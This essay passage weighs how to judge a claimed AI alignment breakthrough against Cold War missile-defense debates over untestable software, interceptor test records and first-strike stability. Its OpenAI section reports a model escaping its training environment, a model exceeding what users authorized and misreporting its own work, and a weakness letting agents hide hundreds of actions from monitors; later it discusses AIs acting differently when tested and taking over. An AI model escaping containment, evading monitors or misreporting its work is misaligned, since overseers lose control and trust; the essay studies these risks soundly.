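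Xi's appeals for human control of AI may be sincere, but a country that is behind also gains if the leading country slows down, so he would have reason to make them even if he were not sincere.

One or both governments may still fear losing control. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr finds that neither side is acting as though a decisive moment were near. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, by most reports he has seen, expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, neither government has yet had to choose between a decisive advantage and its own safety, so we can't infer from their behavior which they would choose. But at the end of 2026, neither government shows much visible restraint that a breakthrough could remove.

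### OpenAI's pauses

The evidence from companies is much better, because they gave things up. OpenAI's case is the best documented, mostly by OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and paused *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes this pause to early signs that a coming model, Astra, could carry out very serious cyberattacks. The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

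On 20 September another model found a way out of the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and the company stopped training its most advanced models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reprints the company's explanation. A week later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorized and how it reported on its own work.

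| What OpenAI held back | How the restraint ended |
|---|---|
| Staff access to the model for long tasks | Access returned after new tests, more alignment work and closer monitoring |
| RL training on the latest models for release | Training resumed after two weeks, with more secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | The run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place |
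| All frontier training | Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had strengthened its containment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

These pauses were expensive, which suggests that OpenAI cared about more than appearances. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt it competitively and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

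Fear of losing control may not have been the whole reason. *Path to Astra* distinguishes two dangers, that criminals might use the model for cyberattacks and that the model might attack something on its own. An alignment method protects only against the second. When OpenAI decided to release Astra, it described the model as its most aligned to date but still restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Such restrictions would probably remain even if a company believed it had made an alignment breakthrough.

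OpenAI may also have been afraid of lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. This isn't self-deterrence in the strict sense, because the harm would come from other people's reactions. The distinction makes little difference to the comparison, since a company that trusted its models not to hack anyone would lose this fear too.

### Anthropic, Meta and the calls to slow down

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Tan's cancellation effect, since waiting adds little safety if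 a rival will go ahead anyway.

But Anthropic then paused some of its work anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In November it reported stricter evaluation rules and a temporary stop to some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It also delayed the pre-training of new models, the first stage of building them, by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said this decision was unrelated to any security incident. According to Exame, Anthropic told Axios that it wanted to strengthen safety. The withdrawal of its promise was therefore a poor guide to what the company would do, and a promise left in place might have been no better.

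Many people in the field wanted something broader. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports more than 1,300 signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever others did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this.

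The two companies committed to evaluators, the easiest part of the plan because evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, and left the harder parts to collective agreement. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma would lead us to expect this.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He seems to disagree with Amodei about whether companies should slow down together, but not about whether a company should hold back a model it doesn't trust.

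By late November some people inside the laboratories were considering much stronger measures, including keeping future models inside the companies permanently and ending the training of more advanced ones. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. The next day OpenAI began putting a new model into ChatGPT, though not one of the systems that had caused the alarm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt.

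### Restraint that ends when confidence returns

In most of these cases, OpenAI stopped when it lost confidence in its control of a system and resumed when it regained that confidence. Altman wrote during the August pause that confidence in safety would "set the pace", according to SmarterX. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, defends the new requirements because, although they slow releases, they "give us greater confidence to safely move forward".

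OpenAI now wants to make this a rule for the whole industry. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that the limits would be adjustable as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grew. A laboratory that announced a convincing alignment method would have a strong argument for raising them. This is good evidence that the comparison with missile defense fits companies, because the restraint exists and a perceived breakthrough is the kind of event that would end it.

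A company behaves well if it stops when a system is dangerous and resumes when the system is safe, but it may be wrong about when the system is safe. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under its new requirements, and the September escape happened 23 days later. The mistake did little damage, and OpenAI noticed it and paused again. A company that made a similar mistake with a superintelligence might not be able to pause a second time.

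OpenAI also decides for itself when its confidence is high enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that laboratories should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier RL run. But as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out, the company has kept its models off the live internet during training and hasn't said what improvements would lead it to reconnect them. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

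One of Altman and Brockman's arguments counts against the comparison. They write that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A company that believed this would keep some restraint after an alignment breakthrough, because alignment would have solved only part of its problem. But OpenAI might not hold to this view if it had a convincing alignment method and a competitor close behind.

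### From companies to states

A company's pause is weak evidence of what a state would do, partly because these pauses were short. Suppose each week of delay costs a company $1 billion and a disaster would cost it $100 billion. A two-week pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points, but a year-long pause would have to lower it by more than 52. OpenAI's pauses suggest that it takes the danger seriously, but not that it would give up a year, let alone leave superintelligence to someone else.

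A state in a race would probably lose even more by delaying. OpenAI risked losing customers to Anthropic, whereas a government may believe it would lose its independence to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine officials who would accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid that. Governments also have less to fear from the courts, regulators and customers that may have prompted much of the companies' caution. All the companies that paused are American, so their behavior is even weaker evidence about China.

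Still, as long as private companies build the most powerful systems in the United States, the country's restraint depends in practice on theirs. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests that the company made the decision itself. If OpenAI or Anthropic came to believe that it had solved alignment, it could resume at full speed without a change in government policy, and the White House accord would not require it to wait. For now, a claim about a breakthrough should therefore be about what a laboratory believes. That would change if the government took over the work or ordered a company to continue a training run that its own engineers wanted to stop.

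## Ask whether the breakthrough can be tested before it is relied on

OpenAI could correct its mistake after the September escape, but an alignment method for superintelligence would have to work the first time it mattered. A national missile shield also has to work the first time, because nobody can test it in a nuclear war beforehand.

Anyone who claims either kind of breakthrough is therefore relying on trials that differ from the real event. Missile defense researchers have run such trials for decades, and experts have argued throughout about what they prove.

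### Parnas's case against trusting the software

A national shield needs software to detect an attack, track the warheads, tell them from decoys, assign a weapon to each and check whether it hit. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust such software. David Parnas was a computer scientist who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel on this problem that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of Reagan's program. He did not object to military research and said his conclusions did not rest on politics.

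His argument starts with why software fails more often than other engineering products. In most mechanical and electrical devices, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so an engineer who tests a device at a few points can infer how it behaves between them. Software has a huge number of distinct states, and engineers can't make the same inference about the ones they haven't tested. A program could handle 1,000 targets correctly and fail at 1,001. Testers can't try every state, so in practice programmers make software reliable by letting people use it and fixing the failures that appear.

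A missile shield would not allow this. Its programmers would have to guess what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of battle. The attack would also knock out parts of the computer network, and nobody could predict which. The war would be over before anyone could find and fix an error. Parnas contrasted this with Vietnam, where programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flights in conditions close to battle, and errors still turn up in combat.

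Parnas had seen engineers build systems that kept working when parts failed, but only where past experience showed which failures to expect, the parts failed independently, the system had spare capacity and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought a missile shield would meet none of these conditions.

Parnas concluded that the software might work, but nobody could know that beforehand. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that the United States could not abandon deterrence if it couldn't trust its shield. If he was right, a sensible government would still fear retaliation after building a shield and would not be tempted to strike first. The danger would be that a government trusted its shield anyway and struck first.

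### The replies from SDI's supporters

The Department of Defense had been more hopeful a year earlier. Its report *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) summarized a study by more than 50 scientists and engineers under James Fletcher. They accepted that the computers of the 1960s could not have run such a defense, but expected that newer technology "in all likelihood" could. They also proposed several layers of defense, each attacking the warheads the one before had missed. The share of warheads that gets through a defense is its *leakage*. If each of three layers has a leakage of 10 percent, the whole system has a leakage of 0.1 percent, and about 30 warheads would arrive from the largest attack the study considered, which had 30,000.

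This calculation assumes the layers fail independently. If all three depend on the same software, an error that causes one to fail may cause the others to fail too, and the leakage could be far above 0.1 percent.

In a letter of 31 July 1985, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to support the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985). In a draft from three days earlier, preserved in the Stanford archive SAILDART (1985), he gave "a determined effort by first class people" excellent chances of success. But he conceded that success might require innovations in program testing as great as the advances SDI needed elsewhere. This was a large concession, since testing was the point in dispute. A later report for SDIO, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, found a gap between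 the testing the system would need and the technology expected to be available.

Other supporters proposed simplifying the software. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* recommended dividing battle control among many stations, so that programmers could solve smaller problems and one failure wouldn't bring down the whole system. Parnas had already agreed that dividing software into small parts helps. But he thought that the surprises in large systems come from how their parts interact, and a decentralized shield would still have many interacting parts. Stations running the same program would also have the same errors.

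SDIO's best argument was that the United States had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete system tests. Its officials could have added that nobody had ever tested the whole American nuclear deterrent either, though both superpowers staked their survival on it.

However, a deterrent can tolerate far more failure than a shield. By McNamara's 1967 figures, more than four in five of the American weapons on alert could have failed without ending assured destruction. A shield that stopped four in five of 30,000 warheads would let 6,000 through. An untested system can therefore be good enough to deter an attack but not to defend against one.

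### The finding on failure in first use

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the dispute, and OTA's *SDI* (1988) largely sided with Parnas. It found "a significant probability" that the shield would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time the country used it in a real war. By "significant" OTA meant large enough to take seriously, but it gave no figure. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance, and admitted that this threshold was arbitrary.

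OTA compared the shield to the long-distance telephone network, which had become highly dependable only after years of use and modification. It found no adequate model for developing or testing software on the scale of a full shield, and thought the system might fail even the more realistic peacetime tests. Engineers would also have to keep changing the software as weapons changed. They would need a way to ensure that no change made a catastrophic failure more likely, and OTA saw little progress towards one.

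A small chance of such a failure would matter more than almost anything else about the shield. Suppose the three-layer defense works as designed 90 percent of the time and lets 30 of 30,000 warheads through. The other 10 percent of the time, it loses nine-tenths of its performance and lets about 27,000 through. On average, about 2,700 warheads would get through, nearly all of them because of the rare failure. Tests of single interceptors can show how well the system performs when it works, but very little about how likely it is to fail this way.

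Parnas sat on OTA's advisory panel, so the report was not entirely independent of him. But the panel also included defense contractor executives, and SDIO's chief scientist attended as an observer. SDIO maintained that adequate testing would be possible. The United States never built the full shield, so events did not settle the argument.

### The Patriot in 1991

Real use doesn't always settle such arguments either. During the Gulf War in early 1991, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at Iraqi Scud missiles. This tested the Patriot against a real enemy and real warheads, although the Scuds were short-range and didn't carry nuclear weapons.

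According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*, the Pentagon's early reports were very positive. The General Accounting Office later found that only 9 percent of the attempted intercepts were reliably successful. Some of the others may also have succeeded, since a lack of good evidence for a hit does not prove a miss. But the early reports claimed far more than the evidence supported, and for a time the public and other governments had little other information.

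A government that wanted to believe in its defense could have come out of that war overconfident in it. A laboratory could become overconfident in an alignment method in the same way, if it used the method for a year without looking closely enough to notice the problems.

### Interceptor tests since 1999

The United States has one system meant to defend the whole country against intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Its interceptors release a *kill vehicle*, a small device that steers itself into a warhead in space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counted 20 tests since 1999, and the interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of them.

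Other counts are slightly higher. PureSource News reported that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for such systems, lists 12 hits and 8 misses in 21 tests between 1999 and 2023. According to American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023), the makers called a successful test on 11 December 2023 the program's 13th intercept. The counts may differ partly because of disagreement over what qualifies as a hit. In one test, the kill vehicle struck its target only a glancing blow. The Missile Defense Agency scored this as a hit, but the Pentagon's testing office scored it as a failure to kill.

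The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives a larger figure: 92 hits in 112 attempts since 2001, or 82 percent. It also says that testing has given the agency confidence in defenses at every range. But the total covers all the agency's programs, including defenses against shorter-range missiles, which are slower and easier to hit, so it is a poor guide to how well the country could defend itself against intercontinental missiles.

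Several of the failures came from faults in the system itself rather than from enemy countermeasures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) lists a kill vehicle that failed to separate from its booster in December 2002, a software error in a diagnostic check that prevented a launch in December 2004, and a support in the silo that failed to retract two months later. The group is a longstanding critic of missile defense, but these failures also show that tests are useful, because they let engineers find the faults when no warhead was on its way.

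The tests were much easier than a war would be. According to the American Physical Society, the Pentagon has consistently rated them low in operational realism:

- Only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile.
- In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.
- When the planners included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference.
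- Nobody has tested the system against several missiles arriving together.

Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then the agency's director, disagreed about at least one test. The day after an interceptor first hit an intercontinental-class target, he called the test realistic and said it replicated a threat the agency was worried about, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. This target was more realistic than earlier ones, but the interceptor still hadn't faced decoys that an enemy had designed to fool it.

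The agency has reasons not to make the tests harder. Each costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency hopes that successful tests will persuade other countries that their missiles are less valuable. That hope makes it difficult to design tests that might well fail. A laboratory that publishes the results of its own alignment tests is in a similar position, since its customers and regulators read them.

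### What 20 tests can show

Even if all 20 tests had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 percent, the agency would need about 300 hits in a row. At the past pace of 20 tests in 25 years, that would take 375 years and cost $60 billion to $90 billion.

The military plans to make up for misses by firing four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of a hit and they fail independently, four interceptors will all miss about 4 percent of the time. But interceptors of the same design can share a flaw that makes them all miss. The United States also has only 44 of them, enough to fire four at each of 11 objects, including decoys.

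The agency relies on computer simulations for what it can't test in flight. According to the American Physical Society, the agency has used optimistic models of its own system and developed its threat models in-house, without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In February 2025 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester warned of gaps in the simulations needed to judge new interceptors (Sherman, 2025, *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*).

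That tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has nevertheless modestly endorsed the system. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* reports that the system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all its sensors are available. This falls far short of claiming that the country is safe, but it is a good model for a claim about alignment because it specifies the threat, the conditions and the limits.

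### The physicists' verdict

The American Physical Society's study group asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It left out Russia and China, whose forces are larger and more sophisticated, and assumed that North Korea would put only one warhead on each missile. Even so, it judged current systems' capabilities to be low and likely to remain so. By then, the United States had spent about $400 billion on missile defense over more than 65 years.

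Laura Grego, one of the group's co-chairs, also worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, so the two organizations' judgments aren't fully independent. But much of the study rests on calculations that anyone can check. The group considered interceptors that would hit a missile while its engines were still burning. To protect Boston from the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel North Korean missile, an interceptor would have to reach it within 145 seconds of launch. About 45 of those seconds would pass before the defender knew where to aim. In the remaining 100 seconds, an interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometers per second would cover less than 500 kilometers. The group found no safe place to put interceptors close enough to a launch site in north-central North Korea.

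Physicists understand rockets well enough to rule out some missile defenses without firing a missile, even though they can't prove that any defense will work. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a mind changes as it becomes more capable, so it is harder for them to rule out a bad alignment method before somebody uses it.

The study also contrasted its findings with contrary high-profile comments, including some by Donald Trump in 2019. Parnas had written that no knowledgeable person would have much faith in an untested shield, but the people who decide whether to rely on one may lack that knowledge.

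The first large-scale tests of Golden Dome, Trump's much larger shield, focused on command-and-control software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). This is the part of missile defense that worried Parnas. Testing the software early is sensible, but that doesn't answer his objection, because no test of these links can include an enemy trying to destroy them.

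### The first critical try

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about alignment. It divides AI development into Before, when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when they are strong enough. Researchers can safely test an alignment method only Before, but it has to work After, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to repair it.

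They compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse absolute power. If he behaves well, you have learned little, because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up, and because misusing pretend powers is a different sort of choice from ordering an army to intimidate parliament.

Researchers could try to deceive an AI into believing that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one researchers need to worry about. Being told that one has a weapon also differs from having built it oneself. A good enough theory of how AI systems think could connect an AI's behavior under deception to its behavior when the chance is real, but researchers would have to rely on that theory the first time it was really tested.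 If AI systems design their own successors, the theory must also cover minds unlike any that researchers have studied.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, for example with space probes, when they have robust tools and a strong theory. They think AI researchers have neither.

They use Newton's physics to show how far a large body of evidence can mislead. In their example, aliens offer humanity great wealth for delivering a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light, and threaten to destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Newton's laws had passed countless tests, but they fail at such speeds. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have had to refuse permission because of that discrepancy, against the advice of scientists with an enormous record of success.

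In the case Parnas describes, the software would be the same one that engineers had built and tested as well as they could, but the enemy and the battle would be new. Yudkowsky and Soares see a different problem with AI, which is that the tested system itself changes and may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

AI developers can run 300 trials in a day, which would take the Missile Defense Agency centuries. This advantage solves the problem of small samples, but not that of unrealistic conditions. A million good decisions by a weak system are very little evidence of how a strong one would behave, just as a million hits on brightly lit targets would be little evidence that an interceptor can hit dark ones.

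AI developers also choose when the decisive trial takes place. An enemy can attack at any time, whether or not a missile shield is ready, but a superintelligence can't misbehave until someone builds it. A developer that isn't satisfied with its tests can wait, unless a rival makes waiting seem impossible.

### Whether gradual progress gives usable evidence

Many AI researchers reply that there may be no sharp line between Before and After. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can check at every step whether their methods still work. Failures would then tend to be mild at first, so people could survive and fix them, and a system that developers have some reason to trust could help supervise the next.

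Suppose developers build 20 generations of AI, each with a 2 percent chance that their alignment method stops working. If any failure would be fatal, they have a 67 percent chance of getting through all 20. If they can repair failures in the first 17 generations, only the last three are dangerous and the chance rises to 94 percent. But suppose an AI could really take over in the first of those three, and this raises the method's chance of failing there to 30 percent. Their chance of getting through all 20 then falls back to 67 percent.

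The disagreement is largely about that one step. Yudkowsky and Soares think it differs in kind from all the others, even if the gain in capability looks small. Their critics can answer that the ability to do harm also grows gradually. An AI can break into a company long before it can defeat a country, so developers will see how it behaves when it has real opportunities to do harm, while the stakes are still limited.

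OpenAI's experience in 2026 gave both sides evidence. The Hugging Face attack showed how OpenAI's agents used a real opportunity while the harm was still limited, and the company caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But the model for long tasks and the September escape both surprised the company, even though they involved only small steps in capability.

The gradual approach also depends on having time between steps. If AI systems took over AI research, as in an intelligence recursion, twenty generations might pass before researchers understood what went wrong in the third. An alignment method that was adequate at the pace of 2026 might not be adequate at that speed.

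### Judging a laboratory's claim

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but Astra could be more aligned than earlier models and still be far from safe. Employees reported that unreleased models had become harder to control, which suggests that alignment methods were not carrying over well to more capable systems.

A laboratory might make a stronger claim, for example that its method had eliminated every failure on a list drawn up in advance. That would be progress, but the method may work on those failures because its designers had them in mind, just as the interceptors were programmed to recognize particular decoys. This problem matters more if AI systems do the alignment research, since they could fix known failures faster than people could find new ones. The result would be more convincing if outsiders picked the failures after the laboratory had stopped changing its method.

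The American Physical Society's *Missile Defense Systems* (2022) recommends that governments judge missile defenses by rigorous tests in realistic conditions and by regular independent review. Similar testing and review would help with alignment, although no reviewer could fully reproduce the conditions that matter most.

Confidence in a claimed breakthrough should rise if:

- the developers predicted in writing how a more capable model would behave, and were right for several generations in a row;
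- the method held up when models had real opportunities to do limited harm, not just staged ones;
- outsiders designed the hardest tests, and the laboratory published the failures;
- the developers can explain why the method works and at what point they would expect it to stop working.

It should fall if:

- the main evidence is an average that mixes easy cases with hard ones;
- the developers adjusted the method after each failure and then reported success on the same tests;
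- the next system is much more capable than any they have tested, or an AI designed it;
- they dismiss small anomalies because everything else went well.

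## Work out what partial confidence permits

Tests like these will seldom justify complete confidence in a missile shield or an alignment method. An honest government is more likely to conclude that its shield would stop most warheads, or that its method would probably keep an AI system under control. Many Cold War strategists concluded that a partly effective shield would defend poorly against a first strike but would help a country that launched one.

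### A leaky shield after a first strike

Country A's shield in the earlier example stopped a fixed number of warheads. Suppose instead that it lets 10 percent of warheads through and that country B has 2,000. If B attacks first with everything it has, 200 warheads arrive, enough to ruin every large city in A. If A attacks first and leaves B with 200 warheads, only 20 get through when B retaliates. Without the shield, all 200 would arrive, so A needs both the shield and the first strike to reduce the number to 20.

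In 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) considered how good a shield would have to be before the United States could stop relying on retaliation. It thought that at most a few tens of nuclear explosions in populated areas would be enough to do intolerable damage. An attack would involve thousands of warheads, so the shield could let through no more than 1 percent of them, and perhaps far less. A's shield leaks ten times as much as this standard allows. But if A strikes first, 20 of B's warheads get through, which is 1 percent of B's original force.

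The shield might also stop a larger share of the surviving warheads than it would of a full attack. B's commanders may have lost contact with their forces, in which case the missiles would launch in small groups over several hours, and nobody could clear a path for them by destroying A's radars first. Strategists call this *ragged retaliation*. If it halved the leakage, only 10 warheads would arrive.

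In a *Pravda* interview four days after Reagan's speech of March 1983, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of planning something like this. He said that defensive measures might appeal to a layman, but that the United States was also improving its offensive forces to gain a first-strike capability. He concluded that a shield able to stop Soviet retaliation was an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Andropov had propaganda reasons to say this, and his own country had a missile defense around Moscow. But Reagan himself had admitted that combining a shield with offensive forces could look aggressive.

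American analysts thought they would react the same way. OTA described a middling shield that could protect either a country's missiles or its cities, but not both. If the Soviets had one, it might look to Americans like part of a plan to strike first. Signs that Soviet leaders believed such a shield would work would alarm Washington, even if American experts thought those leaders were wrong. This is the closest the missile debate came to the idea of a perceived breakthrough, in which a rival has to respond to what the other side believes.

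Some analysts answered that no sane leader would start a war in which even 20 warheads might arrive. That is probably true on an ordinary day, but in a crisis a leader may believe that the other side is about to attack, and that 200 warheads will arrive instead of 20 unless he strikes first.

### Equal shields can have unequal effects

Giving both sides the same shield doesn't necessarily remove the danger. In one of OTA's examples, the Soviets fire 5,000 warheads at 1,000 American silos when neither side has a shield, destroying almost all the missiles in them. The United States can still retaliate with about 4,500 warheads from submarines. OTA then gives each side a shield that can stop 1,250 warheads. The Americans use theirs to protect 250 silos, which saves 700 warheads and raises the number available for retaliation to 5,200. But the Soviet shield stops 1,250 of them, so only 3,950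 arrive.

The loss occurs because the Soviets aim 5,000 warheads at silos that contain only 2,800. Each warhead the Americans stop saves about 0.56 of an American warhead, while each one the Soviets stop reduces the number of American warheads that get through by one. OTA calculated that the American shield would have to be about twice as large as the Soviet one to make up for this. Either 3,950 or 4,500 warheads would have destroyed the Soviet Union, though, so a small shield on each side might have changed little.

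Larger shields could have given countries a reason to attack first. OTA credited this observation to Glenn Kent, a former Air Force general who worked at RAND, which later published his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). Kent distinguished between two kinds of survival. A country has *assured survival* if its shield can stop the enemy's whole arsenal. It has *conditional survival* if its shield can stop only what the enemy has left after a first strike, so the country survives only if it attacks first.

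In Kent's worked example, the United States has 5,000 missile warheads, 2,000 of them in silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union has 7,000, most of them in silos. Each country has a shield that can stop 3,800 warheads.

- If the Soviets strike first, they fire 5,000 accurate warheads at the American silos, and 1,200 get through. They hit some silos more than once and others not at all, so 800 of the warheads in silos survive. With the submarines, the United States has 3,800 left, exactly the number that the Soviet shield can stop.
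- If the Americans strike first, the Soviet shield stops all 1,500 of the warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. The Soviets retaliate with 7,000, and 3,200 get through.

The Soviet Union therefore has conditional survival and the United States doesn't, even though their shields are identical. The example leaves out bombers and assumes the shields work perfectly up to their limit, so it isn't a prediction. But it shows why a government can't judge the effect of a shield without looking at the weapons on both sides.

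### The first-strike stability index

Kent thought that a leader in a crisis might compare the loss from striking first with the expected loss from waiting, which is the loss from striking second multiplied by the chance that the enemy will attack. He thought the usual account of deterrence was wrong to compare attacking with peace, which involves no loss. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) applied Kent's comparison to the arsenals of the time and found no undue instability. They also found that the types of forces and how they were based mattered more than their numbers, so simply cutting both arsenals could make a first strike more tempting.

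Kent and David Thaler later reduced the comparison to a single number. They started with the cost of a nuclear war to one side:

Cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the enemy)

Damage is the fraction of what a country values that the war destroys, including its people, industry, armed forces and leadership. The 0.3 reflects an assumption that each side cares more about limiting its own losses than about hurting the enemy. If each side loses 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.09, or 0.79. Kent and Thaler then divided each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, and multiplied the two ratios:

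Index = (US cost of first ÷ US cost of second) × (Soviet cost of first ÷ Soviet cost of second)

An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first, and 0 means that at least one side could strike first without losing anything.

The table below uses invented damage figures, the same for both sides, to show how the index can change as shields grow.

| Shields on both sides | Damage to the side that strikes first | Damage to the side that strikes second | Cost of striking first | Cost of striking second | Index |
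|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Middling | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Very strong | 5% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.385 | 0.69 |

Without missile defenses, both sides face ruin whoever strikes first, and with very strong defenses, neither suffers much. With middling defenses, a side that strikes first loses a fifth of its country, while a side that strikes second loses most of it.

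Kent and Thaler found the same pattern, though less extreme, in the real forces of about 1989. The contour lines on their map of possible shields run from 0.8 down to 0.4. The lowest values lie in what Kent called a "sinkhole", where the American shield could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet shield about 2,000 to 5,000. Any route from no shields to very strong shields on both sides had to avoid this region. The sinkhole was deepest where the American shield was strong and the Soviet one weak, because the Soviets had few bombers to retaliate with if their missiles could not get through.

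In his RAND memoir, Kent describes taking an official of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization through the whole method. The official walked up to the map, put his finger near the lowest point and said, "This is where we want to be." Kent concluded that no analysis would change the minds of SDI's advocates. This is his side of the story, but it is a useful warning about how people committed to a program can interpret the evidence about it.

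Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought there might be a level of defense that could handle accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries without making a first strike more tempting. But the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

One important weakness of the index is that it measures the advantage of going first, which isn't the same as safety. If one side has a very strong shield and the other has none, few people on the unprotected side would call the situation stable. The index is still high, because the protected side suffers little and the unprotected side suffers terribly whoever strikes first.

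*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) acknowledges that the formula is also partly a matter of choice. Subtracting the two costs instead of dividing them generally gives similar results, but looking only at the cost of striking second, as some Russian analysts did, gives very different ones. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a shield and still disagree about whether it was stabilizing. The weight of 0.3 seems to matter less, since changing it made little difference in Canavan's example with 1,000 three-warhead missiles on each side.

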